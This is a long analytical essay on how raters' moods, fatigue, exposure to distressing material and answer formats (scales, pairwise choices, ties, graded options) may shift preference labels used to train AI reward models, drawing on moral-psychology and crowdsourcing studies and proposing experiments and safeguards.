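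In PRISM, participants rated several models' replies to the same opening message together, so a shift in a rater's scores mostly doesn't affect comparisons within one of those sets, but it can distort comparisons across conversations or people. A developer could remove a shift that affected a whole session by subtracting each rater's session average from their scores in that session, but this would also remove a real difference in quality if the responses in that session happened to be worse.

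Even within one sitting, a shift that affects a rater's opinions of two responses equally may not cancel exactly, because scales have ends. Suppose her opinions would put the responses at 8 and 5, but the scale stops at 7. She records 7 and 5. If her mood lowers both opinions by one point, she records 7 and 4, and the gap grows from two points to three. A developer who keeps only the order of the responses is unaffected, but one who trains on the scores will treat the wider gap as information about the responses.

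### What an effect of 0.11 does in each format

The illustrative figures below convert the average effect of disgust that Landy and Goodwin found, d = 0.11, into several formats. They assume that felt values follow a bell curve, that an effect found with stories about wrongdoing would carry over to AI responses, and that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 on a 7-point scale and 25 on a 100-point scale.

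| What raters record | Without disgust | With disgust |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrongness from 1 to 7 | 4.00 | 4.17 |
| Average wrongness from 0 to 100 | 50.0 | 52.8 |
| "Unacceptable" verdicts on an act that divides people evenly | 50% | 54.4% |
| "Unacceptable" verdicts on an act that most people condemn | 90% | 91.8% |
| Wins for Response 1 over an equally good Response 2, with disgust present only for the rating of Response 2 | 50% | 53.1% |
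| Wins for Response 1 over an equally good Response 2 in a direct comparison, with disgust affecting both equally | 50% | 50% |

The figures for verdicts come from a simple model in which people call an act unacceptable once it seems bad enough to pass a threshold. If the act divides people evenly, the threshold is at the middle of the bell curve, where people are most concentrated, and a shift of 0.11 of a standard deviation moves 4.4% of them past it. If 90% of people are already past the threshold, fewer are just short of it, so the same shift moves only 1.8% past it.

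The figure for separately rated responses is below 54.4% because the difference between two ratings contains the noise of both. The standard deviation of that difference is about 1.41 (the square root of 2) times that of a single rating, so a shift of 0.11 single-rating standard deviations is only 0.078 standard deviations of the difference. The Bradley-Terry model uses a slightly different curve, which would give 53.5%.

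A differential shift of the same size would have a similar effect on a direct comparison, and possibly a larger one. Ratings vary partly because some people are stricter than others, and strictness cancels out when one person judges both responses. If differences in strictness account for half of the variance in the ratings, the favoured response wins 54.4% of the time.

A differential shift also affects the labels most when the responses are closely matched, which is when a developer has the least other evidence about which one people prefer. With the noise of two ratings, as in the 53.1% figure, the shift would raise a 76% win rate to 78.4%, but a 98.3% win rate only to 98.6%.

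To illustrate their hypothesis, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suppose that strain changes the chance of preferring a response by 10 or 15 percentage points. By the same conversions, starting from an even split, that would take a differential shift of about 0.36 or 0.54 standard deviations, roughly three to five times the average effect of disgust. Lasting strain might well have a stronger effect than a bad smell, but the experiments on passing emotion don't support effects that large.

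### Why a coarse scale hides the shift but keeps it in the average

On a 100-point slider, a shift of 2.8 points moves nearly everyone's rating by two or three points. The equivalent shift on a 7-point scale is 0.17 of a point, which nobody can record because the scale takes only whole numbers. A rater whose felt value rises from 5.2 to 5.37 records a 5 both times, but one whose felt value rises from 5.4 to 5.57 goes from recording a 5 to recording a 6.

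If felt values are spread evenly between the whole numbers, a shift of one-sixth of a point will move about one rater in six across a rounding boundary, changing her recorded rating by a full point. The other five ratings stay the same, but the average across all raters still changes by about one-sixth of a point.

A yes/no verdict is even coarser. If an act divides people evenly, 44 of every 1,000 verdicts flip and the rest stay the same. Someone reading through the labels wouldn't notice those 44, because each is an ordinary answer to a hard question. Asking raters whether their mood affected them would also be of little use, because most would correctly say that they would have given the same answer anyway.

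A small shift in felt value shows up in the average rating only because raters differ. If every rater's felt value were exactly 5.0, a shift of 0.17 would round back to 5 and change no recorded rating. The ends of the scale can also hide a shift. If most raters already give a response the top mark, a cheerful mood cannot raise its average much, though a bad mood might still lower it. The reverse applies when most ratings are at the bottom.

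### Severity and verdict

Joshua May's case against the importance of disgust centers on the difference between moving along a scale and crossing a threshold. His main example is an experiment by Wheatley and Haidt, in which people hypnotized to feel a pang of disgust at a trigger word read about Dan, a student council representative who picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. They rated him from 0 ("not at all morally wrong") to 100 ("extremely morally wrong"). The average rating was 2.7 among people who read the story without their trigger word and 14 among those who felt the disgust.

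Several philosophers described this as people condemning Dan for no reason. May replies that a rating of 14 is still near the "not at all" end, so disgust made people slightly less approving without making them think he had done wrong. The pattern is similar for acts that people condemn anyway. May notes that the average for a bribery story in the same research rose from 78.73 to 91.28. In the foul-smell experiment, which used a 7-point scale with lower numbers for harsher judgements, the average was 3.75 without the smell, 3.15 with a mild one and 3.18 with a strong one, all on the harsher side of the midpoint.

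May also compares the effect of disgust with that of how easy a text is to read. In an experiment by Simon Laham, Adam Alter and Geoffrey Goodwin, people rated an act 7.54 out of 10 for wrongness when the story was easy to read after three in a difficult font. They rated it 8.70 when the story was hard to read after three easy ones. May considers this difference of about one point similar to the effects of disgust. The comparison makes disgust look less special as an influence on moral judgment. It may also worry developers, because it suggests that the layout of a labelling page could change ratings as much as a rater's disgust.

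He asks researchers to calibrate the scales, because it isn't clear that 50 out of 100 marks the point where "acceptable" turns into "wrong". They could measure how far ratings move for something that obviously matters, such as whether the victim is a living thing, and for something that obviously doesn't, such as the font. He adds that someone whose rating of bribery moves from 79 to 91 may only be surer that it is wrong, without thinking it any worse than before.

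His argument relies on averages, but an average can stay on one side of a threshold while many people cross it. Landy and Goodwin put the effect of the foul smell at d = 0.75, which, together with the averages above, implies a standard deviation of about 0.8. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 63% of people without the smell and 86% of people with it would have scored on the harsher side of the midpoint. Two averages on the same side therefore can't rule out that disgust reverses verdicts. The calculation doesn't show that it does, because these scores are averaged over four stories and the original effect is probably too high.

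May considers a version of this objection for Dan's story. An earlier manuscript of the study reported that two of the 63 participants rated Dan above 65, and May dismisses them as outliers. That is reasonable if the goal is to learn how moral judgement typically works. But two people in 63 is about 3%, as large as the change in choices that an effect of 0.11 would produce, and a developer has to count those labels too.

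A pairwise comparison also has no fixed threshold between right and wrong, so May's distinction protects the labels only when one response is clearly better.

### Whether a changed verdict is a mistake

In his 2018 book *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, May extended his argument to wording, holding that framing would undermine moral beliefs only if people regularly lost or reversed them when a case is reworded. Four replies affect how a developer should interpret a shifted label.

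McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute his estimates of how often framing affects moral judgements and argue that the effects would be a problem even if his estimates were right. This is plausible for preference labels if the affected judgements are the close ones, because a small share of all labels can be a large share of those that settle a difficult question.

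Estimating that share requires testing the same people twice. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that earlier research on moral framing gave each version of a case to different people, and they argue that such designs alone can't accurately measure the extent of the effect. Suppose that "unacceptable" verdicts rise from 50% to 54.4% between two groups. The same rise could occur if 4.4% of people would change their minds in one direction, or if 24.4% would change one way and 20% the other. In the second case, nearly half of the labels depend on the condition.

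Demaree-Cotton, in *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, objects to the test itself, arguing that an irrelevant influence undermines a judgement only if it works through a bad process, such as wishful thinking. She imagines that an experimenter makes her angry before she reads about a possible wrong. The anger makes the topic feel important, so she thinks carefully about whether the victim suffered an injustice and concludes that he did. In a cheerful mood, she would have daydreamed about the weekend and decided that everything was fine. Her verdict depends on her mood, but she reached it by good reasoning.

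If a low mood makes a rater read more closely and notice that a response gives the wrong dose of a medicine, the mood has improved her label. A developer who found that labels varied with mood would therefore need a check on quality, such as whether raters caught known errors, to tell which mood produced better labels. This argument doesn't help with evenly matched responses, where there may be no error to catch.

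Kauppinen, in *What Is Sentimentalism?*, accepts that researchers have overstated the influence of induced emotion but denies that this settles what role feeling plays in morality. Emotions might explain why people came to regard cheating or cruelty as wrong, even if a bad smell has almost no effect on what they say about a particular case. His view therefore allows that integral emotion may influence the labels. May (2019), replying to his critics in *Defending optimistic rationalism*, calls his own optimism cautious and only of the "glass half full" sort.

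### Ratings and choices that disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is the best-known comparison of response formats in preference labelling. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. Annotators rated individual responses from 1 to 7 and separately compared responses in pairs, where they could answer "equal". The researchers then converted the ratings into pairwise preferences and checked them against the direct choices.

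They reported that the two formats disagreed about 60% of the time. For people, the breakdown over 500 comparisons was as follows.

| Result | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same answer in both formats | 40.6% |
| Equal ratings, but a winner in the direct choice | 27.5% |
| A winner by ratings, but "equal" in the direct choice | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements involve a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The winner reversed in only 14.2% of comparisons, but that is about a third of the comparisons in which both formats produced a winner.

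Ratings produced more ties (40.8%) than direct choices did (30.9%), as one would expect from a coarse scale. People rated about 80% of responses above 4 out of 7 and gave many of them a 7. Two responses that both get a 7 are tied even if the rater thinks one is better.

Some of the disagreement between ratings and direct choices may have little to do with the format. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's direct choices with the majority choice of three others. Agreement was 62.7%, with half a point given when only one side answered "equal". Under the same rule, agreement between the ratings and the direct choices is about 63%, so changing the format produced roughly as much disagreement as changing the annotator. The comparison is rough because the paper's examples suggest that different people supplied the ratings and the choices, in which case the 63% would reflect both changes.

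Bansal and colleagues asked annotators to explain a few of the contradictions. In one case, people choosing directly between two responses preferred one because it was dense with information and found the other dull, while people giving ratings penalised the dense response for not following the instructions. This agrees with the constructed-preference view that each format brings different considerations to mind. But the paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which annotators favoured dense responses when rating and gave accuracy more weight when comparing. The examples show that such differences occur, but they don't establish a general pattern.

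The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo rated and compared the same kinds of responses, and its ratings contradicted its choices in 58% of about 42,000 comparisons. The two formats can evidently disagree even without human mood or fatigue.

The format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its pairwise choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B. They compared these picks with responses from an OpenAI model. When people judged by direct choice, Alpaca-7B alone won 33.9% of comparisons, rising to 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on choices. When people judged by ratings, the improvements were 5 points for the model trained on ratings and 4.3 for the one trained on choices. The clear advantage of training on choices had disappeared,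 and the 0.7-point difference is too small to favor either model.

The study used models that are now long out of date, and the responses were short, so its 60% disagreement rate between formats is not a good estimate for current labelling. It also didn't record anyone's mood. It still shows that a developer can't treat direct choices and ratings converted into preferences as the same kind of label.

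### What a tie option does

An "equal" button lets a rater with no preference avoid inventing one. Based on the arithmetic, it probably doesn't protect the labels from small shifts, even though it gives raters an option for near-ties, where a shift has the most effect.

Suppose two responses are equally good and raters answer "equal" whenever the felt values are close enough. If the margin is set so that 30.9% of answers are ties, the rate Bansal and colleagues found for direct choices, each response wins about 34.5% of the time. A differential shift of 0.11 raises the favoured response to 37.5% and lowers the other to 31.7%. Ties stay at about 31% because about as many raters move from the disfavoured response to "equal" as from "equal" to the favoured one, so the tie rate gives almost no sign of the shift.

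The result then depends on how the developer handles ties. Bansal and colleagues removed them before training on pairwise choices, because the usual training rule requires a winner. In this example, removing ties leaves the favoured response with 54.1% of the labels, compared with 53.1% if every rater had been forced to choose. The share is higher because the raters who chose a tie would have split almost evenly if forced to choose. Counting each tie as half a win for each response would give 52.9%.

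These differences are small, and they are based on the assumption that mood doesn't change how readily a rater answers "equal". But a tired rater, for example, might answer "equal" to finish sooner, and a developer who discards ties would then lose more labels from the end of each work shift.

### Graded preferences

Graded formats, such as the six options in HelpSteer3-Preference, fall between a simple choice and a full rating. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) considers four answers: "better than", "slightly better", "slightly worse" and "worse than". Merging the two favourable grades, and likewise the two unfavourable ones, gives the ordinary binary label but loses information. The paper treats the binary label as graded feedback with two levels and extends the usual training rule to more levels.

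*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses ordinal regression, a statistical method for answers that have an order but no fixed distance between them. In its standard form, cut-points divide the range of possible differences between two scores into bands. A small positive difference makes "slightly better" the likely answer, and a large one makes "significantly better" more likely. The method is meant to train a reward model whose score differences are correct in size as well as sign.

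A graded scale therefore lets more of a shift in judgement reach the training data. If two responses are equally good and the differential shift is 0.11, 3.1% of labels change in a binary format. With four grades, and cut-points at zero and one standard deviation on either side, 6.9% change, because a rater can move from "slightly better" to "better" without changing her choice. In May's terms, a graded comparison adds severity to the verdict that a binary one records.

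That is no reason to prefer binary labels, because the additional detail also gives the developer more information about real differences in quality and makes a shift easier to notice. But if May is right that people sometimes use a scale to show how sure they are, rather than how large their preference is, a confident rater may choose "much better" where a hesitant one who sees the same gap chooses "slightly better". A mood that makes people more confident would then change their responses even if they saw the same gap.

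### How many people it would take to see the shift

The format that hides a shift in single labels also makes the shift harder to detect in a study. Suppose researchers put one group of people into a disgusted mood, leave another group alone, and collect one answer from each person. The table shows roughly how many people they would need per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11 at the usual 5% significance level. Like the earlier conversions, these figures assume bell curves.

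| Answer from each person | People per group |
|---|---|
| Fine rating, such as a slider | 1,300 |
| Rating from 1 to 7, centred on 4 | 1,360 |
| One of four grades | 1,470 |
| Yes/no verdict that divides people evenly | 2,040 |
| Yes/no verdict that 90% of people share | 4,000 |
| Choice between two equally good responses, with a differential shift of 0.11 | 4,080 |

Detecting a shift takes only slightly more people with a seven-point scale than with a slider. A yes/no verdict takes over 50% more people than a slider, even at the most favourable split, and roughly three times as many when the verdicts are lopsided. Pairwise choice, the usual format for reward models, takes the most. If the shift affected both responses equally, it would cancel out, and no number of people would reveal it in pairwise choices.

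Researchers would need fewer people if they tested each person in both moods. If a person's two slider ratings correlate at 0.5, about 650 people in total would be enough, compared with 2,600 split between two separate groups. But people who go through both conditions are more likely to guess the experiment's purpose, and Ghelfi and colleagues found that many people guessed even after tasting only one kind of drink.

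No published experiment appears to have induced an emotion and also randomly varied the number of points on the response scale. In the disgust experiments, Wheatley and Haidt's participants marked a line that the researchers later divided into 100 points, while Schnall and colleagues used a seven-point scale. But those experiments also differed in their stories and in how they induced disgust, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the scale.

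Without such an experiment, the conversions depend on the assumption that people carry the same felt value into every format and that the format affects only how finely they report it. The constructed-preference view gives a reason to doubt this. A slider for a single response may prompt a rater to ask how she feels about it, which according to Schwarz is when an incidental mood has most influence. Two responses side by side may prompt her to look for differences instead. In that case a direct comparison would reduce even a differential shift, and the 53.1% figure would be too high. A hurried rater might instead pick whichever response feels better, in which case the figure would be too low.

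## Whether laboratory findings hold for paid raters

In most of the disgust experiments, people judged a few short stories in a single session, after one unpleasant experience. A paid rater may compare AI responses for months, under written guidelines, and lose income if a client rejects her work. Some of these differences should make incidental emotion affect her labels more than the laboratory averages suggest, and others should make it affect them less. Nobody appears to have induced a mood in preference raters and compared their labels with those of calm raters. The closest evidence comes from hate speech labelling, small online jobs and content moderation.

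### One film clip or three weeks on a queue

Sadness from a film usually fades within ten minutes, so the number of labels it can affect depends on how fast the rater works. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James et al., 2023), paid online crowd workers spent about 15 seconds marking each tweet as hateful or not. At that pace, a worker would label 40 tweets in ten minutes. If one tweet in 20 were upsetting, the next would arrive after five minutes, before the feeling had worn off. A rater who needs five minutes for each pair of long responses would finish only two pairs in ten minutes. The effect should therefore be larger in quick work with a steady supply of upsetting items than in slow work.

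Months of exposure could make raters more or less sensitive, depending on the emotion. Nina Strohminger, writing in Emotion Researcher, points out that people who regularly see cadavers or open wounds become less sensitive to disgust, while people who regularly face depressing events become more prone to sadness. If raters are similar, the maggot question will bother a rater less in her third month than on her first day, but months of working a crisis queue may make her more prone to sadness.

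Strohminger adds that passing sadness tends to improve memory and attention to detail, while a lasting tendency to sadness is associated with vaguer and less accurate memory. Researchers who use a sad film in an experiment might therefore conclude that low moods help raters catch mistakes, even though a rater who has felt low for weeks would miss more of them.

A rater's earlier items also change what she compares the next one with. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a 2016 review, reports that people liked funny film clips more after a film that had put them in a bad mood than after one that had cheered them up. In another experiment, people in a pleasant room rated their lives more highly than people in an unpleasant one, but their own housing lower.

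A rater who goes from a description of abuse to a request for a birthday poem might enjoy both of the poems she compares more than usual. Because both would gain equally, her choice between them would not change. Across thousands of varied items, some judgements may shift towards the rater's mood and others away from it, so the average shift should be smaller than in an experiment with one kind of story.

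After a few hundred comparisons, a rater may also check for wrong numbers and missing steps by routine, without asking herself how she feels about a response. But Schwarz expects people to rely more on their feelings under time pressure, so a quota that makes her hurry would counteract the effect of routine.

### Stories, guidelines and the people who judge

Most AI responses describe no wrongdoing, so findings about moral condemnation may not carry over to them. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* (2021) tested whether mood affects answers to more ordinary questions. The researchers put people into good or bad moods and asked about their working conditions, health and personality. Most participants' moods changed as intended, but their answers changed little or not at all, and the researchers got the same result in a replication.

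Mood did seem to affect answers to a few single questions about having too much to do, job satisfaction, and relations with other people. The researchers ran so many tests that some of these results could be false positives. Participants were also describing their own lives, not judging a text. Still, the result suggests that mood should affect comparisons of factual answers less than moral judgements. It is less reassuring about responses to loneliness or grief, where Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strain to matter most.

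Detailed guidelines should shrink the effect too, because they give raters something to consult besides their feelings. Hettiachchi's team interviewed nine workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. All nine worked there mainly for the money, and most put the task instructions ahead of their own opinions because a client can refuse to pay. One said he would follow a client's definition of hate speech if given one, and would otherwise use his own. Another said she sometimes put her values first and got into trouble for it.

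The team's larger study, with 109 other workers, suggests that raters disagree considerably even when they have guidelines. Each worker first marked 15 tweets as hateful or not, then sorted 15 different tweets into five categories of hate speech or "not hate speech", with a description and examples for each category. Agreement on whether tweets were hateful, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.15 in the first round and 0.16 in the second.

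The labels themselves changed a good deal when workers had more detailed guidance. Of the tweets that the research team considered harmless, workers marked 28% as hateful in the first round and 50% in the second, by the published counts. The longer definitions may not have caused the change, because five of the six options in the second round meant "hateful" and that round always came last.

Paid raters also differ from the usual laboratory sample. Contractors who need the income have a reason to read carefully, and those who find the material unbearable are likely to leave, so those who stay may be less easily affected than students. But students come to the laboratory from unrelated experiences, while contractors may share a work queue, a quota and a manager. These shared conditions can put many raters in the same mood at once, even if they don't make any one rater's mood more influential.

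### When people notice where a mood comes from

If noticing the source of a mood weakens its influence, a rater who knows that her work is upsetting should be less affected by the mood it causes. The evidence for this is weaker than its fame suggests. *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983) reports the experiment in a small, unusual room, for which Schwarz and Clore divided 61 undergraduates among at least four combinations of mood and explanation, so the groups averaged at most about 15 people.

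The nine later replications had between 118 and 401 participants each, and most found no effect of mood on life satisfaction. They leave little support for the claim that noticing the source of a mood removes its effect on ratings. If sad and happy people give the same ratings anyway, there is no effect to remove. The replication of the bitter drink experiment adds little support either, because unsuspecting participants judged as harshly after sweet punch as after bitters.

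Passing moods may have little influence whether or not raters notice what caused them, which is somewhat reassuring for developers. But developers would be unwise to rely on raters to correct for a mood that does influence them, since raters may not know they are in one.

### What crowd workers report and what researchers have measured

One of the nine workers whom Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed said his mood could affect his hate speech labels. On some days, he said, he might think "I hate how sensitive the whole world is today" and choose "not hate speech". He said something he had read could also influence him. The researchers did not compare his labels on good and bad days, so his account shows that a worker believes in the effect, not how often it happens.

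His example goes against the usual laboratory prediction, since his irritation would make him more lenient. He had also told the interviewer that he strongly favoured free speech, so a bad mood may have strengthened an opinion he already held, as May suggests disgust does. If bad moods make a free speech enthusiast more lenient and a cautious colleague more severe, they will increase disagreement without changing the average much. His irritation also may not have been wholly incidental, because a complaint that people are too sensitive is partly an opinion about hate speech.

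Researchers have measured how mood relates to performance more often than how it relates to the direction of judgement. In *Just the Right Mood for HIT!*, Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020) asked 600 Mechanical Turk workers to pick a cartoon character that matched their mood. About 74% reported a pleasant mood and 23% an unpleasant one. Each worker then did one of four tasks: finding a shop's rating on a map, judging whether a review was positive, reading distorted letters or naming an animal in a picture. They worked either on an ordinary web page or through one of two chatbots with different conversational styles.

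Mood significantly affected accuracy only when workers looked up ratings through a chatbot. With an enthusiastic chatbot, workers in pleasant moods were right 68% of the time and those in unpleasant moods 46%. With a more reserved one, the figures were 63% and 43%. The gaps are large, but each group had about 50 workers, perhaps 11 of them in a bad mood. Four jobs and three interfaces also allow 12 such comparisons, and at least two would be significant by chance about 12% of the time. Workers in unpleasant moods who looked up ratings on the ordinary web page averaged 76%, so a bad mood did not make workers inaccurate in general.

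Of these jobs, judging reviews was the most like preference labelling, and Qiu and colleagues report that workers' accuracy at it did not differ significantly by mood. With the reserved chatbot, workers in unpleasant moods completed more optional reviews, an average of 10.8 against 7.2, but found the work more demanding.

The researchers did not assign moods at random, so the results are hard to interpret. Someone who reports a bad mood may also have slept badly or be working in a noisy room. Reported mood can be misleading. In three experiments in *Affect and creative performance on crowdsourcing platforms*, crowd workers whom the experimenters had made happy did better on creative tasks, while workers who only reported feeling happy did worse.

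Lower accuracy does not necessarily bias the labels, since a tired rater's mistakes may be evenly spread. But fatigue could bias them indirectly if, for example, a rater too tired to check two medical answers chose the longer one, which would lead a reward model to favour length. None of the studies of crowd workers' moods described here tested for this.

### Two routes from distressing work to preference labels

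Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk draw on press investigations and academic research to list the conditions content moderators and safety labellers work under: repeated exposure to violence and abuse, high daily volumes, insecure contracts, little mental health support and pressure to continue while distressed. These conditions make a lasting change in mood plausible, but they don't show that anyone's labels changed.

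Strain from other work could carry over into preference labels. For example, a contractor might sort descriptions of assaults in the morning and compare holiday itineraries in the afternoon. If the morning's work changes which itineraries she prefers, the strain is affecting labels for prompts that contain nothing upsetting. A developer who examined only the preference data would not see the cause.

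Incidental emotion can also come from distressing prompts in the preference work itself. A rater with no safety duties may compare ten responses about self-harm in an hour and then judge a response to someone whose cat has died. The developer could see this exposure in the preference data and spread the difficult prompts out, but that would not help a contractor who arrives already strained from another queue.

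How much carried-over strain matters depends on how many raters do both kinds of work. If strain moved 3 in 100 of those raters' choices, the overall share would shift by 0.15 percentage points with 5% of raters doing both, and by 2.4 points with 80%. Public sources rarely report this overlap, how companies assign people to tasks, or what each person has seen. They do describe AI companies hiring through a few outside vendors, which makes some overlap likely. But these companies also employ specialists, and a chemist hired to compare chemistry answers probably doesn't sort abusive messages.

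Exposure to claims at work can change the direction of a judgement without changing mood. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, ran an experiment with 199 people at a global moderation company, mostly in India and the Philippines. Moderators who saw false claims during their work later believed those claims more. This is an example of the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a claim more credible after seeing it before.

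This experiment is stronger field evidence than the interviews because it studied people doing their actual job. It also suggests a problem for preference labelling that has nothing to do with emotion. A rater who has read the same false claim about vaccines in fifty responses might come to prefer responses that contain it. This shift would be differential, because it would favour only those responses. Researchers who find that exposure changes labels therefore need to check whether the change came from raters' feelings or from what they had read.

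### An experiment that would decide the matter

A direct test would randomly assign working preference raters to a block of distressing items or a block of neutral ones, then give everyone the same comparisons. The blocks should match in length and difficulty, or tiredness could cause a difference. Their subjects should also differ from those of the comparisons. If the comparisons involved grief, raters who had just read twenty messages from bereaved people might choose a gentler reply because they had learned something about grief, so a block about cruelty to animals would be a better test of mood.

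The comparisons need at least three kinds of pair:

- In emotional pairs, one response comforts the user at length and the other moves quickly to practical help. Here Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict a shift towards comfort.
- In neutral pairs, two responses to a factual question are about equally good. A shift towards the longer or more confident response would show an effect outside emotional topics.
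- In pairs with a known error, one response contains a mistake that a careful rater should catch. These measure accuracy separately from direction.

Researchers must also measure mood to confirm that the distressing block changed it, but putting a feeling into words may remove its influence, as in the experiment that Schwarz cites. They could ask a random half of the raters about their mood before the comparisons and the other half afterwards. If the labels shifted only among those asked afterwards, asking about mood beforehand might work as a safeguard.

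The experiment should also randomly assign each rater one answer format: a plain choice, a graded choice, or a separate slider for each response. If distress lowered both slider scores equally and did not change the choices, the shift would be common. If it also changed the choices, the shift would be differential. Varying the format would also test whether people judge responses the same way when they use a slider as when they make a choice, an assumption required for calculations from laboratory effect sizes.

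The team should fix the analysis in advance, because with three kinds of pair, three formats and several measures of mood, some comparison will probably look significant by chance. It should name one main outcome, such as the share of comforting responses chosen in emotional pairs, and state how small a shift would count as negligible. It should also decide how to treat raters who quit. If more raters quit the distressing block than the neutral one, those who remain will be hardier than the neutral group, and the comparison will understate the effect. A study with one answer per person would need thousands of people, but collecting many comparisons from each rater would reduce that number.

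To test whether strain builds up over weeks, which one afternoon's exposure can't show, a company with both safety and preference queues could randomise the order in which new contractors work on them. One group would do three weeks of safety labelling before preference labelling, and the other would start with preference labelling. If strain does build up, the groups should differ most when the first group changes queues.

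Randomising the order also eases an ethical problem, because raters see no more distressing material than the job already requires. Qiu and colleagues consider it unethical to put crowd workers in unpleasant moods for research. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose comparing raters under neutral and stressful conditions, but only after an ethics review, because such studies could retraumatise people. Raters in either experiment would need to know what they might read and be able to stop without losing pay.

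If the labels shifted in emotional pairs and the shift grew with exposure, that would be the first direct evidence for the rater-state view. A precise estimate close to zero after three weeks would support the sceptics. On the constructed-preference view, the shift should be largest for pairs on which calm raters already change their minds. To identify those pairs, a few hundred people should label every pair twice beforehand, without either block.

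### What existing logs could show

Companies could learn a lot before running any experiment, because their systems record who labelled what and when. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose estimating a rater's recent exposure from the share of sensitive prompts among her last items, and using the times of her labels to estimate how long her sessions and breaks were. Public datasets often include times, but they don't reliably identify raters and usually don't record what each rater had seen before.

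A queue that serves prompts in random order creates a natural experiment. By chance, some raters will get six distressing prompts among their last 20 and others none, so a researcher can compare their next labels as if she had assigned the exposure. The comparison is no longer valid if raters can skip prompts, because those who feel worst may skip the most.

The table gives the most likely interpretation of several patterns. It combines the signs that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose with some that follow from the other explanations.

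| Pattern in the labels | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Choices drift during a session as distressing prompts accumulate | Exposure within preference work |
| Choices differ for some time after a rater leaves a safety queue | Strain carried over from safety labelling |
| Choices drift during every session, whatever the prompts | Tiredness or boredom |
| Many raters change on the day of a guideline update | The new guideline |
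| Raters change their answers equally often in both directions | Unstable preferences or slips |

Drift in raters' choices over months is especially hard to interpret because the responses change too. If a new version of the language model writes warmer and better replies, raters will choose warm replies more often without any change in their own preferences. Even after a researcher accounts for such changes, a correlation in ordinary logs between exposure to upsetting material and raters' choices can't prove that the exposure affected those choices, since managers may send the most experienced raters to the most upsetting queues.

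### Safeguards during data collection

Showing raters some items twice is probably the most useful precaution, since it measures how often their answers change and can reveal whether the changes favour one kind of response. Suppose raters see 1,000 pairs once early and once late in the working day, and change their answer on 200 of them. If about 100 changes go towards the more comforting response and 100 away from it, time of day has at most added noise. If 130 go towards it and 70 away, comforting responses have gained six percentage points by the end of the day. A split that uneven would rarely occur by chance if the answers were independent. The PRISM ratings show that people score identical exchanges very differently, but those repeats weren't designed to test for a change during the day. Repeating 5% of items would add about 5% to the cost of labelling.

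Randomly assigning items takes almost no effort. If distressing prompts are equally likely to come before any kind of pair, the mood they cause won't systematically affect one topic or batch of responses more than another. It can still lead raters to favour one style of response wherever that style appears. Developers should also randomise which response raters read first. In an experiment on consumer choice, happy people who saw every option before judging any liked the last one more than unhappy people did. With a fixed order, such a tendency would consistently bias the labels.

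Breaks plausibly help raters, but there is little direct evidence that they do. One of the workers in the 2023 interviews said that she could keep going on other jobs but had to leave her computer about every half hour when labelling hate speech. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, simulated a system that considers annotators' mood and tiredness when choosing who should label each item. It reduced labelling errors compared with choosing on past accuracy alone. But the annotators were also simulated, and Mortágua assumed that fatigue lowered their performance by 2% or 4%. The result shows that a scheduler could reduce errors if fatigue has this effect, but it doesn't establish that real raters are affected this way or that breaks would help them recover. A company could test this by randomly varying the timing of breaks and comparing raters' answers to repeated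 items.

Reminders seem to work better when they direct attention to the judgement itself. Lin and colleagues found that prompts to consider accuracy protected moderators from believing repeated falsehoods. The evidence for general warnings is weaker. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) reports that repetition increased belief by an average of 0.34 standard deviations when researchers warned people, before they first saw the claims, that some might be false, and by 0.44 when they gave no such warning. The difference was not significant. Marking particular claims as true or false did change the effect of repetition.

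These findings concern belief in repeated claims, so they apply to mood only by analogy. They suggest that a warning that mood may affect answers would reduce mood's influence less than a question about the item, such as which response contains a factual error. For a reply to a grieving user, the question might be which response would help her more tomorrow. But that wording changes what the label measures, so developers should use it only if they want to measure that.

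Raters' welfare justifies limiting their exposure to distressing material and giving them access to counselling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that these measures may also make preference labels more reliable, which a company could test by introducing the measures for some teams before others.

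## Whether a shift in labels survives averaging and reward model training

A mood or wording that changes raters' choices would matter little if later stages of training removed its effect. Nobody has trained a reward model on labels from raters in a known mood, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of a derivation about preference labelling, experiments with deliberately corrupted preference labels, and measurements of other biases in public reward models, such as higher scores for agreement.

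### What more labels remove

Averaging more labels reduces random error but not a shift in one direction. For an evenly split pair with n independent labels, the random error in the average is typically about 0.5/√n. This equals a shift of three percentage points at about 280 labels and a shift of one point at 2,500. With more labels than that, the shift is the larger error.

Most preference datasets have only one or a few labels per pair, so averaging happens mainly across pairs, inside the reward model, which scores every response with the same parameters. Accidental errors, such as picking the worse of two recipes, are unrelated to the content of the responses and tend to cancel out across raters. But if strained raters lean towards comforting responses in thousands of conversations, the reward model can reduce its loss by scoring comforting responses more highly.

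A simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) includes both kinds of error. Each artificial response has 20 numerical features, and a fixed set of weights turns them into a true reward. One labeller uses the true weights but makes a random error on each comparison. The other uses weights that are shifted in one direction. A model can recover the relative sizes of the true weights from enough of the first labeller's labels, but it learns the wrong weights from the second labeller's, however many it has.

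### From a shifted share to a shifted model

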